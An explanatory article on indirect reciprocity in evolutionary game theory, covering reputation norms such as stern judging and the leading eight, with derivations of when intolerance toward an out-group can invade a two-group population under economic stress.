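# How intolerance toward out-groups evolves in reputation-based populations with two groups

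## How can reputation keep strangers helping each other?

Indirect reciprocity means helping people who have helped others, expecting third parties to notice and help in return. Biologists and economists use it to explain why humans cooperate with strangers they will never meet again, when kinship and the hope of repayment by the same person give them little reason to. The theory is part of evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviors spread or die out when individuals who do well leave more offspring or attract more imitators.

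Reputation keeps strangers helping each other by letting people withhold help from those who don't deserve it. But when a population contains two recognisable groups, divided by religion or skin colour, for example, some members may begin to treat everyone in the other group as undeserving. In *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress*, Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2014) asked when this kind of intolerance can spread through a population that starts without it. Their model, like most related models, extends a simpler one without groups.

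### The game, the reputations and the newcomers

The donation game randomly pairs two people from a very large population, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse, which leaves both with what they had. If everyone helped, each person would gain b − c over one turn as donor and one as recipient. But the two will never meet again, so the donor does better in that encounter by refusing, whatever other people do. Any reason to help has to come from outside the encounter, and how strong it must be depends on the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c.

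In this game, reputation gives people a reason to help strangers. Others see each person as either good or bad. A strategy consists of an action rule, which determines whom to help, and an assessment norm, which determines whether a witnessed act makes the donor good or bad. The action rule can depend on both the recipient's reputation and the donor's own, which makes four situations and therefore sixteen possible rules, including "help everyone" and "help no one".

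Norms differ in what they use to judge a donor. A first-order norm uses only the donor's act. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, so refusing to help someone with a bad reputation can be judged differently from refusing to help someone with a good one. A third-order norm adds the donor's previous reputation. With two acts, two kinds of recipient and two kinds of donor, there are eight cases to judge as good or bad, which gives 256 possible norms. Combining these with the sixteen action rules gives 4,096 strategies.

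A donor who means to help fails to do so with probability ε, while a donor who means to refuse always refuses. Onlookers cannot tell such a failure from a deliberate refusal. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta interpret these failures as poverty: the donor would have helped but could not afford to. Under this interpretation, ε measures economic stress.

To test whether a strategy lasts, theorists suppose that everyone in a population follows it, then let a few people switch to another. They call these people mutants, whether the new behaviour comes from genes or imitation. While mutants are rare, they deal only with residents, the people who still follow the original strategy, so the test compares what mutants and residents each earn when dealing with residents. If mutants earn more, the new strategy invades. If the two earn the same, theorists compare how well each does against mutants. A strategy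 that no rival can invade is evolutionarily stable. The test covers only the start of an invasion, so it doesn't show whether successful mutants replace the residents or coexist with them.

### Why image scoring fails

The obvious norm is first-order, meaning you are good if you helped and bad if you did not. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a version of it. A player's score rose by one with every act of help and fell by one with every refusal. Each player also had a threshold and helped anyone whose score reached it. There were 100 players and 125 random meetings per generation, so a player took part in only two or three meetings. Players had offspring in proportion to their earnings. In one run with b = 1 and c = 0.1, every player had a threshold of zero after 166 generations, the strictest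 threshold that still allows help to a newcomer with a blank record.

When one offspring in a thousand adopted a random strategy, the result was no longer stable. Discriminating players drove out the defectors. Players who helped nearly everyone then drifted in, because almost nobody was left to exploit them. Once they were common, the defectors came back, and the cycle repeated endlessly.

The problem is easier to see when the score is a single good-or-bad label. Suppose everyone starts out good, and donors help the good and refuse the bad, but an attempt to help fails with probability ε. A donor ends a round with a good name only by meeting a good recipient and then not failing, so each round multiplies the share of good people by 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, that share falls from 100% to 90%, 81% and 73% over the first three rounds, and by round 22 it is below 10%. One accidental failure starts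 a chain, because the next donor follows the rule and refuses the person who failed, gets a bad name for it, and is refused in turn. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, reaches the same end point, a population in which everyone is bad.

Image scoring also gives donors the wrong incentives, which seems to me the deeper fault. A donor earns the same good reputation by helping a bad person as by helping a good one. If that reputation is worth more than c, what the donor gives up by helping, the donor does best to help everybody; if it is worth less, the donor does best to help nobody. Helping the good and refusing the bad keeps defectors out, but it is never the single best course. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) describes the system as able to keep out unconditional defectors, players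 who never help anyone, but still open to other strategies.

The economist Robert Sugden had suggested a fix in 1986, which he called standing. A person loses good standing by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone in bad standing. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, compared image scoring and standing in a model with errors and found that only standing could support indirect reciprocity. Standing requires more information, though, because an onlooker has to know something about the recipient as well as the act.

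### The leading eight

In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 strategies and found eight, known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation both high and stable. The eight share most of their rules. In all of them, a donor who helps a good person is judged good and a donor who refuses a good person is judged bad, whatever the donor's earlier reputation. A good donor who refuses a bad person stays good. The eight also share the same rules for action, under which donors help good people and good donors refuse bad people.

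That settles five of the eight cases. The other three are a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help one. Each can be judged good or bad, which gives eight norms. The labels L1 to L8 and the names follow *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025); the labels Ia to IIIb are Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's.

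| Family | Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | What a bad donor does on meeting a bad recipient | Bad donor's new reputation after helping | Bad donor's new reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ia (L1), standing | good | help | good | bad |
| I | Ib (L2), consistent standing | bad | help | good | bad |
| II | IIa (L3), simple standing | good | refuse | good | good |
| II | IIb (L4) | good | refuse | bad | good |
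| II | IIc (L5) | bad | refuse | good | good |
| II | IId (L6), stern judging | bad | refuse | bad | good |
| III | IIIa (L7), staying | good | refuse | bad | bad |
| III | IIIb (L8), judging | bad | refuse | bad | bad |

The families differ when a bad donor meets a bad recipient. In family I, the donor helps, because helping restores its good reputation. In family II, the donor refuses, and refusing restores its good reputation. In family III, neither choice restores it, so the donor refuses and can regain a good reputation only by helping a good recipient later.

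Two of the family II norms, stern judging and simple standing, come up often. Under stern judging, it is good to help a good person or refuse a bad one, and bad to refuse a good person or help a bad one. Simple standing differs only in that helping a bad person is also good. These are the only second-order norms in the set, so an onlooker using either can ignore the donor's past.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested each norm only against mutants who shared it but acted differently. In *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013) also allowed mutants with other norms, using error rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and benefit-to-cost ratios from 1.2 to 3. Strategies that resisted mutants with their own norm also resisted mutants with other norms. The leading eight were stable in every case and earned the most. At an error rate of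 0.01 and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, they earned about 99% of the available payoff, compared with 91% for the best of the other stable strategies.

"Resist" needs qualifying here. If everyone uses stern judging and acts on it, nobody deliberately helps a bad person, which is the only case that simple standing would judge differently. A newcomer with simple standing therefore behaves exactly like everyone else and earns exactly as much. Consistent with this, Sigmund reports that selection favors neither norm in a population that mixes the two, so their proportions can drift.

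Peña and colleagues widened the search to norms that also consider what the other player did, 1,048,576 combinations of rule and norm in all, and tested them in other games. All of the leading eight remain stable in every prisoner's dilemma, the class of games that includes the donation game. In two other kinds of social dilemma, only consistent standing and stern judging do well. Peña and colleagues attribute this to consistency, meaning that under these two norms the people who count as good are exactly those who act as the strategy prescribes. Simple standing lacks this property because people are supposed to refuse help to the bad, yet those who help them anyway still count as good. The other six norms remain relevant here because the two-group models also use the donation game.

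### Stern judging, worked through

Take a population in which everyone judges sternly, helps the good and refuses the bad, and let g be the share of good people. With probability 1 − g a donor meets a bad recipient, refuses, and comes away good. With probability g the recipient is good. The donor then tries to help, succeeds with probability 1 − ε and comes away good, or fails and comes away bad. After a round of this, the share of good people is

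(1 − g) + g(1 − ε) = 1 − εg.

The value of g stops changing when g = 1 − εg, which gives g = 1/(1 + ε). There is no collapse this time, because a person who failed once has a bad reputation only until their next turn as donor.

A single unconditional defector added to this population refuses every recipient and gets a good reputation only when the recipient is bad. That happens with probability 1 − g, so the defector has a good reputation for a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the time. This reputation is undeserved and exists only because honest people sometimes fail. Without those failures, there would be no bad recipients to refuse.

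What does each of them earn? Count one turn as donor and one as recipient. A resident gives help with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is the chance of meeting a good person and not failing, and receives it just as often. So

resident's payoff = (b − c)(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

The defector pays nothing and receives help when both in good repute and lucky in the donor:

defector's payoff = b · ε(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

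The factor (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) is common to both. The defector does better when bε is larger than b − c, which rearranges to

b/c < 1/(1 − ε).

Here it is in numbers, for b = 2 and c = 1:

| ε | Share of residents who are good | Share of time a defector looks good | Resident's payoff | Defector's payoff | b/c below which defectors invade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.11 |
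| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2.5 |

When 10% of attempts to help fail (ε = 0.1), a defector gets a very low payoff, and cooperation is safe from defection as long as the benefit of helping is at least 12% greater than its cost. When half of all attempts fail, cooperators and defectors do equally well at b/c = 2, and a slightly higher failure rate gives defectors the advantage.

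A donor who actually helps a good person loses c and gets a good reputation instead of a bad one. Under stern judging, that reputation lasts until the donor's next turn to give, and on average the donor is a recipient once in that time. They then gain b, unless the person meant to help them fails to do so, which happens with probability ε. The expected gain is therefore b(1 − ε), and helping is worthwhile when b(1 − ε) > c. This threshold depends on other people's failures but not the donor's own, because a donor whose attempt fails neither loses c nor earns a good reputation.

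### The other families

The same threshold holds for all of family II and, as Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta note, for family I, though defectors get help differently there. In family I, a defector who turns bad stays bad, because only helping can restore a good reputation. But the defector still receives help from bad donors, who help bad recipients to restore their own reputations. At ε = 0.5, about 38% of residents are bad at any moment, and the defector again breaks even at exactly b/c = 2.

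Family III gives defectors neither opening. Refusing to help a good person makes a defector bad, and only helping a good person can make the defector good again. Neither good nor bad donors help bad recipients, so the defector ends up with nothing. Residents earn something whenever b exceeds c, so defectors can invade only if b < c, when helping would be pointless anyway.

Family III's strictness makes an honest person who fails wait longer to regain a good reputation. This leaves fewer people good than under stern judging, and the gap grows with stress. The share of good people settles at 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1 that is 90%, against 91% under stern judging, but at ε = 0.5 it is 50% against 67%. With b = 2 and c = 1, the residents' payoff at ε = 0.5 is 0.25, against 0.33 under stern judging. Under high stress, family III populations earn less than forgiving ones but are just as hard to exploit.

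Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta let players sometimes defect secretly, with some probability of being discovered. As errors become rare, an honest population in any of the three families resists occasional cheats only if the benefit of help, b, times the probability of discovery exceeds the cost of helping, c. Nowak and Sigmund had found much the same rule for image scoring, with the probability of knowing the other player's score in place of the probability of discovery. Both rules resemble the one for stern judging, since the benefit, discounted by the chance that reputation takes effect, has to cover the cost.

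### Exact conditions under noise

For a long time, the general results applied only in the limit where errors almost vanish, and researchers mostly had to compute results for larger errors case by case. This is a problem if ε is meant to represent serious hardship. Glynatsi and colleagues removed the restriction. They calculate how much more a person with a good reputation today will earn over the long run than a person with a bad one, and call the difference Δv. It is finite because the effect of today's reputation fades over time. A strategy is then evolutionarily stable if and only if its action rule meets one condition for each of the four combinations of donor's and recipient's reputation. The increase in the donor's chance of a good reputation from helping, multiplied by Δv, must be greater than c where the rule is to help and less than c where the rule is to refuse.

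Image scoring fails this check because it is a first-order norm, under which helping raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by the same amount whoever the recipient is. That increase cannot be both large enough to make helping good recipients worthwhile and too small to make helping bad recipients worthwhile.

For stern judging and simple standing Δv is simply b before failures to help enter the sum, and the result is a formula that covers three kinds of error at once:

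b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)(1 − δ)].

Here μ is the probability that onlookers assign the opposite of the reputation the norm prescribes, ε is the failure rate as before, and δ is the probability that onlookers mistake a refusal for help. When μ and δ are zero, the condition reduces to the threshold derived above, but it now guards against all fifteen rival action rules, not only unconditional defection. A failure rate of 0.1 alone requires b/c above 1.11, while all three errors at 0.1 require b/c above 1.54. Mistaken reputations are the most harmful of the three errors because they cause people who deserve help to be refused it and people who don't to receive it.

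Stern judging usually wins when researchers simulate competition between norms, but it tolerates exactly as much noise as simple standing. Glynatsi and colleagues averaged the earnings of all fifteen kinds of mutant and found that mutants fall further behind the residents under stern judging than under simple standing. Staying, one of the two family III norms, is stable under the widest range of conditions, which fits with its immunity to defectors.

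All of this assumes shared assessment, meaning that everyone always has the same opinion of each person and the whole population makes the same mistakes in judgement. Observers in Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's model judge for themselves, but they see every act and never misjudge one, so those with the same norm still agree. Schmid, Ekbatani, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that when people see different things and make separate mistakes, the leading eight can split a population into camps that barely cooperate.

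## What does an intolerant strategy do, and how is the two-group model built?

People can disagree about someone's reputation even when nobody makes a mistake, if some of them hold the other group to a different standard. To study this, Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta took their earlier model, gave everyone one of two visible labels, and let some people's conduct and judgements depend on these labels.

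### The population

The population is infinite, and people still meet at random. A share y belongs to group A and a share 1 − y to group B. Everyone can see who belongs to which group, nobody changes group, and y stays constant. Anyone meets a member of A with probability y and a member of B with probability 1 − y, so members of a small minority interact mostly with outsiders.

Everyone follows the same one of the leading eight, and both groups have the same economic stress, ε. Here ε represents poverty, but Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta mention that it can also be read as the chance of getting caught when trying to cheat in secret.

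As in the model without groups, people see every act, judge it privately and never misjudge it. Donors also judge themselves. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta explained in their earlier paper that they left out misjudgements because these would lead even people who share a norm to hold different opinions, and the number of opinions to track would soon be too large to compute. In that paper they tested a milder case, in which a few people start with false opinions, as after a rumour. Under about 850 strategies, the false opinions survived and the people who held them earned more than the rest, but none of these strategies was stable.

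Repeated mistakes do more damage than a single rumour. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how a disagreement about one person can spread, because it affects how people interpret that person's later dealings with others. The two-group model rules this out, so any disagreement in it comes from intolerance, but its population agrees more than a real one would.

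### The four rules

A tolerant person ignores labels. An intolerant person acts and judges in the same way, with four exceptions:

1. They never help a member of the other group.
2. They judge every donor from the other group bad, whatever the donor did.
3. They always judge a donor from their own group good for not helping an outsider.
4. They always judge a donor from their own group bad for helping an outsider.

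Intolerant people still use the common action rule and norm within their own group. An intolerant member of group A helps other members who have a good reputation, and thinks badly of a member who refuses to help them.

The last two rules don't depend on the outsider's reputation or the donor's motives. An A who wanted to help a B but lacked the resources looks good to intolerant As, just like one who refused out of spite. Poverty therefore improves a tolerant person's reputation among intolerant members of their own group and damages it among tolerant people.

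How much the four rules add depends on the norm. Under stern judging, where refusing to help the bad is good and helping them is bad, anyone who regards all outsiders as bad already follows the other three rules. The other seven norms need the extra rules. Under simple standing, for example, helping a bad person is good, so without the fourth rule an intolerant A would think well of an A who helped a B. In family I, where bad donors help bad recipients, an intolerant A with a bad reputation would help Bs if it weren't for the first rule.

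The second rule has no effect on anyone's earnings once the other three are in place. An intolerant A never helps a B, and when it judges an A who deals with a B, it ignores the B's reputation, so its low opinion of Bs never affects its decisions.

### One act and three verdicts

Suppose an A helps a B who has a good reputation among tolerant people. A tolerant observer from either group judges the donor good, because all of the leading eight approve of helping a good person. An intolerant A judges the donor bad for helping an outsider. An intolerant B also judges the donor bad, only because the donor is an A, even though the person helped is a fellow B.

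Here are the verdicts on this act and three others, for a donor from group A whom tolerant people consider good:

| What the A donor does | Tolerant observer | Intolerant A | Intolerant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a B whom tolerant people consider good | good | bad | bad |
| Tries to help the same B and fails | bad | good | bad |
| Refuses a B whom tolerant people consider bad | good | good | bad |
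| Helps an A whom only intolerant Bs consider bad | good | good | bad |

When the recipient is a good B, the donor cannot look good to both tolerant people and intolerant As, so one label of good or bad per person is not enough. The model records what A residents, B residents and newcomers each think of a person, which gives eight possible combinations. It tracks these combinations separately for people in each of the three categories.

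It also has to record the combinations themselves, not only how many people each side considers good. Take stern judging and a tolerant population with a few intolerant newcomers in group A. Let p(good, bad) be the share of A residents whom other residents consider good and newcomers consider bad. An A resident can get this pair of reputations in three ways: by helping a B whom residents consider good, by helping an A who already has this pair, or by refusing an A whom residents consider bad and newcomers good. With g for the share of people whom residents consider good,

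p(good, bad) = (1 − y)g(1 − ε) + y[(1 − ε)p(good, bad) + p(bad, good)].

Three similar equations cover the other pairs. With two equal groups and ε = 0.1, residents consider 91% of the As good, while newcomers consider only 17% of them good. The newcomers' figure is so low because they blame an A for helping a B, and then blame anyone who helps that A.

If the two sides' opinions were independent, both sides would see about 16% of As as good (0.91 × 0.17). Only 9% are seen that way, because helping a B earns a good reputation on one side and a bad one on the other. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) treats different groups' opinions of a person as independent to simplify its equations. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta did not need that approximation, but they had to solve most cases numerically.

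### What decides an invasion

Newcomers gain ground if they earn more than the residents of their own group. Let θ(A→B) be the probability that an A resident helps a B resident when the two meet, and let M stand for a newcomer in group A. Count one turn as recipient and one as donor. Then

A resident's payoff = b[yθ(A→A) + (1 − y)θ(B→A)] − c[yθ(A→A) + (1 − y)θ(A→B)],

newcomer's payoff = b[yθ(A→M) + (1 − y)θ(B→M)] − c[yθ(M→A) + (1 − y)θ(M→B)].

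The first bracket in each line is the help a person receives, worth b each time, and the second is the help that person gives, at a cost of c each time. Newcomers meet only residents, so there is no term for one newcomer helping another.

θ is zero whenever the donor is intolerant and the recipient is an outsider. Otherwise, in families II and III, θ is (1 − ε) times the share of recipients whom the donor considers good. In family I, donors who consider themselves bad also help recipients they consider bad, which increases θ.

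In the stern-judging example, with b = 2 and c = 1, a resident earns 0.82, the same as without groups. The intolerant newcomer refuses to help every B and most As, and so helps in only 8% of meetings, compared with 82% for a resident. The newcomer loses little by helping, but residents consider them good only 9% of the time, so they receive little help. They earn 0.09, and intolerance does not spread at this level of stress.

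### Intolerance and in-group favouritism

In-group favouritism means helping one's own group more than others. Intolerant people do this too, but they also condemn outsiders and any insider who helps an outsider. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta call this out-group hostility and distinguish it from favouritism.

Psychologists have reason to distinguish the two. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, describes a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, nearly all of which rated themselves above every other group on qualities such as trustworthiness and honesty. How highly a group rated itself was essentially uncorrelated with how much distance it kept from outsiders.

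The two are harder to separate in the models. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) defines favouritism as cooperation only within the group, and allows observers to judge a donor by one norm for dealings with insiders and another for dealings with outsiders. Nakamura and Masuda give the example of a double standard that approves of helping insiders and disapproves of helping outsiders. Intolerant people do something close to this when they judge their own group. Nakamura and Masuda also find favouritism when nobody has a double standard but each group keeps its own information.

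A newcomer to the stern-judging population above might refuse to help any B but judge everyone as tolerant people do. This newcomer favours the in-group without blaming any A for helping outsiders, and so goes on helping As whom residents consider good. Residents consider the newcomer good half the time, and the payoff is 0.49. That is less than a resident's 0.82 but more than five times what the intolerant newcomer earns. In this example, an intolerant person loses more by condemning members of their own group than by shunning the other group. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta test only the full set of four rules, so their results concern this demanding kind of intolerance and need not hold for simple favouritism.

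Neither kind of newcomer can actively harm outsiders, because the worst a person can do in the donation game is withhold help. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* distinguishes a lack of cooperation from competition, in which people spend resources to make others worse off for their own gain. The model covers only a lack of cooperation, so it leaves out violence, theft and expulsion.

### The states and the steps between them

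The residents of each group are either all tolerant or all intolerant. This gives three kinds of population: TT, where both groups are tolerant; IT, where group A is intolerant and group B is tolerant; and II, where both are intolerant. TI is the same as IT with the groups swapped.

Four steps connect them. The papers label each step with a bar separating the newcomer from the residents, who are listed with A first. The newcomer is on the left of the bar when joining A and on the right when joining B.

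- First invasion, I|TT: intolerant newcomers enter group A of a tolerant population.
- Reversal, T|IT: tolerant newcomers enter A after it has become intolerant, while B is still tolerant.
- Second invasion, IT|I: intolerant newcomers enter B after A has become intolerant.
- Return, T|II: tolerant newcomers enter A when both groups are intolerant.

Each step has its own payoff comparison, because the residents' opinions differ from one state to the next. In TT the residents agree about everyone, so only their shared opinion and the newcomers' matter. In IT the two groups disagree, but tolerant newcomers in A judge as the Bs do. In II, tolerant newcomers agree with neither group. *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (Martinez-Vaquero, 2023) keeps the same four rules and steps but allows stress to differ between the groups.

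### What the set-up leaves out

The payoff comparison covers only the start of an invasion, so a population won't necessarily reach IT, where every A is intolerant, even if the conditions for the first invasion hold. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta leave open how an invasion ends. Finding out requires simulations that follow a population beyond its first newcomers.

The model also includes only one kind of newcomer at a time. It assumes that new behaviour appears rarely enough for reputations to settle before the next change, which excludes intolerance arising in both groups together. This omission hardly matters while both sets of newcomers are rare, because they almost never meet. Once they are common, each group's refusals would affect the other's reputation and payoffs.

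People also cannot hide or leave their group, and a single trait divides the whole society in two. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta point out that real people differ in many traits, that they don't all use the same ones to classify one another, and that a trait's importance can change over time. They expect different results with more groups or other ways of classifying people. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) notes that predefined groups are common in this literature. In its own model, people form impressions of groups defined by their members' strategies.

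Reputation in the model has only two values, and everyone knows about every act. With two values, one refusal can undo a long record of generosity. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta mention a model by Tanabe and colleagues in which image scoring can be stable with three values but not with two. A finer scale can therefore change which norms last, but we can't tell from the two-valued model whether it would also change the conditions under which intolerance spreads.

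## When can intolerance enter a tolerant population?

Intolerance can enter a tolerant population under norm families I and II when economic stress is high enough or the benefit-to-cost ratio is low enough, and it enters a minority more easily than a majority. It never enters under family III. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found this by solving the reputation equations numerically for each of the leading eight. They plot the results as shaded regions in charts of stress against group size and give no formula. Martinez-Vaquero found the same pattern nine years later at b/c = 2.

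If group A is tiny, an intolerant newcomer in A meets almost only members of group B and refuses to help them, as an unconditional defector would. Intolerance therefore enters a tiny group under the same conditions as defection, which are b/c < 1/(1 − ε) in families I and II and b < c in family III. In a larger group, intolerant newcomers still help some fellow members, so the outcome depends on how many of those members they approve of and how tolerant people judge that help.

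### Solving the case of stern judging

The published equations have an exact solution under stern judging. The derivation uses the disagreements between residents and newcomers about group A, beginning with those about an A resident who has just acted as donor.

- If the recipient was a B whom residents consider good, the two sides now disagree about the donor. Residents approve of a donor who helped and newcomers disapprove; if the donor tried and failed, the verdicts are reversed.
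- If the recipient was a B whom residents consider bad, the donor refused, and both sides approve.
- If the recipient was another A, both sides apply stern judging to the same act, so they disagree about the donor only if they already disagreed about the recipient.

Let g = 1/(1 + ε) be the share of people whom residents consider good, as before, and D the share of As about whom the two sides disagree. Then

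D = (1 − y)g + yD, which gives D = g.

The level of disagreement does not depend on the size of the group. With ε = 0.1, the two sides disagree about 91% of As, even if only one person in a hundred is a B. Interactions within the group pass every disagreement on to the next donor and never reduce the total. If outsiders are rare, reputations take a long time to reach this level of disagreement, but the model compares payoffs only after reputations have settled.

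Let q be the share of As whom both residents and newcomers consider good. Residents approve of a share g of As, so the share whom only residents approve of is g − q. The two sides also disagree about a share g of As, so the share whom only newcomers approve of is g − (g − q) = q. Newcomers therefore approve of a share 2q of their own group, and the tolerant residents think badly of half of those.

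An A can earn the approval of both sides by refusing a bad B, by helping an A whom both sides consider good, or by refusing an A whom both consider bad. People whom both sides consider bad are a share yεq of the group, because they got there by failing to help someone whom both sides consider good. So

q = (1 − y)ε/(1 + ε) + y[(1 − ε)q + yεq],

which gives q = ε/[(1 + ε)(1 + yε)]. The share of their own group that newcomers consider good is twice that,

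2ε/[(1 + ε)(1 + yε)].

With two equal groups and ε = 0.1, this is the 17% from the earlier example. It rises with stress because As who are unable to help Bs look good to people who think nobody should help Bs. In a group that makes up 20% of the population, it rises from 18% at ε = 0.1 to 61% at ε = 0.5. Martinez-Vaquero's numerical results show the same effect. Under some conditions, intolerant newcomers become more willing to help their own group as stress rises.

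A newcomer who refuses to help a B looks good to residents only if that B is bad. When newcomers approve of an A, residents also approve of that A half the time. Helping that A therefore earns newcomers a good reputation half the time, but refusing would do so equally often, so helping their own group does not improve their reputation. Residents consider newcomers good a share ε/(1 + ε) of the time, the same as for an unconditional defector.

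The payoffs follow. A resident gives and receives help with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). A newcomer receives ε times as much help as a resident and gives 2yε/(1 + yε) times as much. Compared with residents, then, newcomers lose b(1 − ε) in help received and save c(1 − yε)/(1 + yε) in help given, with both amounts multiplied by the same factor. They invade when the saving is larger:

b/c < (1 − yε) / [(1 + yε)(1 − ε)].

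The same steps for simple standing, the other second-order norm in family II, give a similar condition without the factor 1 + yε:

b/c < (1 − yε) / (1 − ε).

The table shows how high stress must be before intolerance can enter.

| Share of the population in the newcomers' group | Stern judging, b/c = 1.2 | Stern judging, b/c = 2 | Stern judging, b/c = 3 | Simple standing, b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
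| close to 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

These conditions are harsh unless b/c is close to 1. At b/c = 2 and y = 0.2, intolerance is advantageous only if more than 60% of attempts to help fail, and at that failure rate residents help each other in only about a quarter of their meetings. At b/c = 1.2, a failure rate of one in four is enough.

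### Why minorities are more exposed

In the stern judging formula, group size y affects only how much help newcomers still give. Residents ignore labels, so neither their earnings nor the help newcomers receive depends on y. A smaller group contains fewer people whom an intolerant member still has to help.

When b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.7, intolerant newcomers receive help worth 0.247 per round whatever the size of their group. If their group makes up 20% of the population, helping fellow members takes away 0.043 and leaves them 0.204, more than a tolerant resident's 0.176. If their group makes up 60%, helping takes away 0.104 and leaves them 0.143, so intolerance fails to enter.

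In a society divided 40 to 60 with b/c = 2, intolerance can enter the smaller group but not the larger one when stress is between 0.72 and 0.83. Under stern judging, for any benefit-to-cost ratio above 1, intolerance cannot enter a group that makes up more than 1/(2 − ε) of the population. This cutoff is about 53% at ε = 0.1 and two thirds at ε = 0.5. Simple standing has no such cutoff, because its benefit-to-cost threshold stays above 1 for any group smaller than the whole population.

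The newcomers gain because most of the people who could expect their help are outsiders. The Bs help As and Bs alike, so the newcomers are not reacting to discrimination, competition or fear of being outnumbered, all of which might make a real minority hostile.

This also means that y matters only as the probability that an A meets another A, which equals the group's share of the population because people in the model meet at random. If members of a small group mostly met each other, y would be larger in the same formula, and it would be harder for intolerance to enter. The prediction that minorities are more vulnerable therefore depends on how the groups mix as well as on their sizes.

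### Do intolerant newcomers outdo defectors?

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta observe that intolerance spreads under the same conditions as unconditional defection. They add that intolerant people earn more than defectors, because their own group cannot distinguish them from its other members, and conclude that selection favours intolerance wherever there are two recognisable groups. If defectors instead earn more, economic stress should produce general selfishness before it produces intolerance.

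In the stern judging calculation, the remark is wrong at the moment of entry. Intolerant newcomers have the same reputation as defectors and so receive exactly the same help, but they also pay for the help they give some members of their own group. They always earn less. These are the payoffs for b = 2, c = 1 and a group of 20%:

| ε | Resident | Intolerant newcomer | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
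| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.273 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.300 |
| 0.7 | 0.176 | 0.204 | 0.247 |
| 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.178 |

Between ε = 0.5 and about 0.61, defectors can enter this group but intolerant people cannot. Above that range, both can enter, but defectors gain more. The conditions for entry are the same for both only when the group is tiny.

Under simple standing, nobody loses a good reputation by helping a bad person, so an intolerant newcomer from group A improves their reputation by helping other As. With two equal groups, b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, this newcomer earns 0.30 and a defector earns 0.16, but a resident earns 0.82, so neither can enter. Intolerance can enter only when b(1 − ε) is less than c, meaning that a good reputation is worth less than the help needed to earn it. Anyone who helps then does worse than someone who never helps.

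Perhaps the remark is about a later stage, when intolerant people are common enough to meet and help each other. At y = 0.2 and ε = 0.61, newcomers would indeed consider about 92% of their fellow newcomers good. But once both groups are intolerant, defectors can enter more easily than they could in the tolerant population. An A can earn a good reputation among intolerant As just by refusing to help a B, and that reputation brings help only from other As, whom one meets with probability y. Under all the family II norms, helping then does better than defecting only if b/c is above 1/[y(1 − ε)], which is about 13 for a group of 20% at ε = 0.61.

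Selection therefore favours intolerance over tolerance under these two norms, but it favours plain defection even more. The model can explain why hardship would lead to intolerance rather than defection only if something outside the model limits defection. For example, people who would never openly refuse to help their own group might still refuse outsiders, or people might copy intolerant neighbours more readily than selfish ones.

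### Why family III keeps intolerance out

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta attribute the family's resistance to a rule that the other two lack, under which a person with a bad reputation can recover only by helping someone with a good one.

The rule is enough to prove the result, and the proof is easiest under staying (IIIa). Under that norm, a donor who meets a good recipient becomes good by helping and bad by refusing, while meeting a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. A newcomer is therefore good only if they helped the last good person they met. This requires that the person was an A, that the newcomer approved of that A, and that the attempt to help succeeded.

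Residents consider a share 1 − ε of people good. Write q again for the share of As whom both sides consider good, which takes a different value under this norm. The newcomers are then good a share yq of the time, so the help they receive is worth b(1 − ε)yq per round. Helping those same As costs them c(1 − ε)yq. They also help some As of whom only they approve, which adds to the cost and does nothing for their reputation. They can therefore earn at most

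(b − c)(1 − ε)yq,

while a resident earns (b − c)(1 − ε)(1 − ε). Since q cannot exceed 1 − ε, and y is less than 1, the newcomers earn less than residents for any b above c, whatever the stress and whatever the size of the group. Under judging (IIIb), the other norm in the family, they do worse still, because a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad.

Under judging, with two equal groups, b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.5, residents consider intolerant newcomers good only 8% of the time, compared with 33% under stern judging. The newcomers lose more by helping their own group than they get back, so they lose about 0.05 per round overall, while residents gain 0.25.

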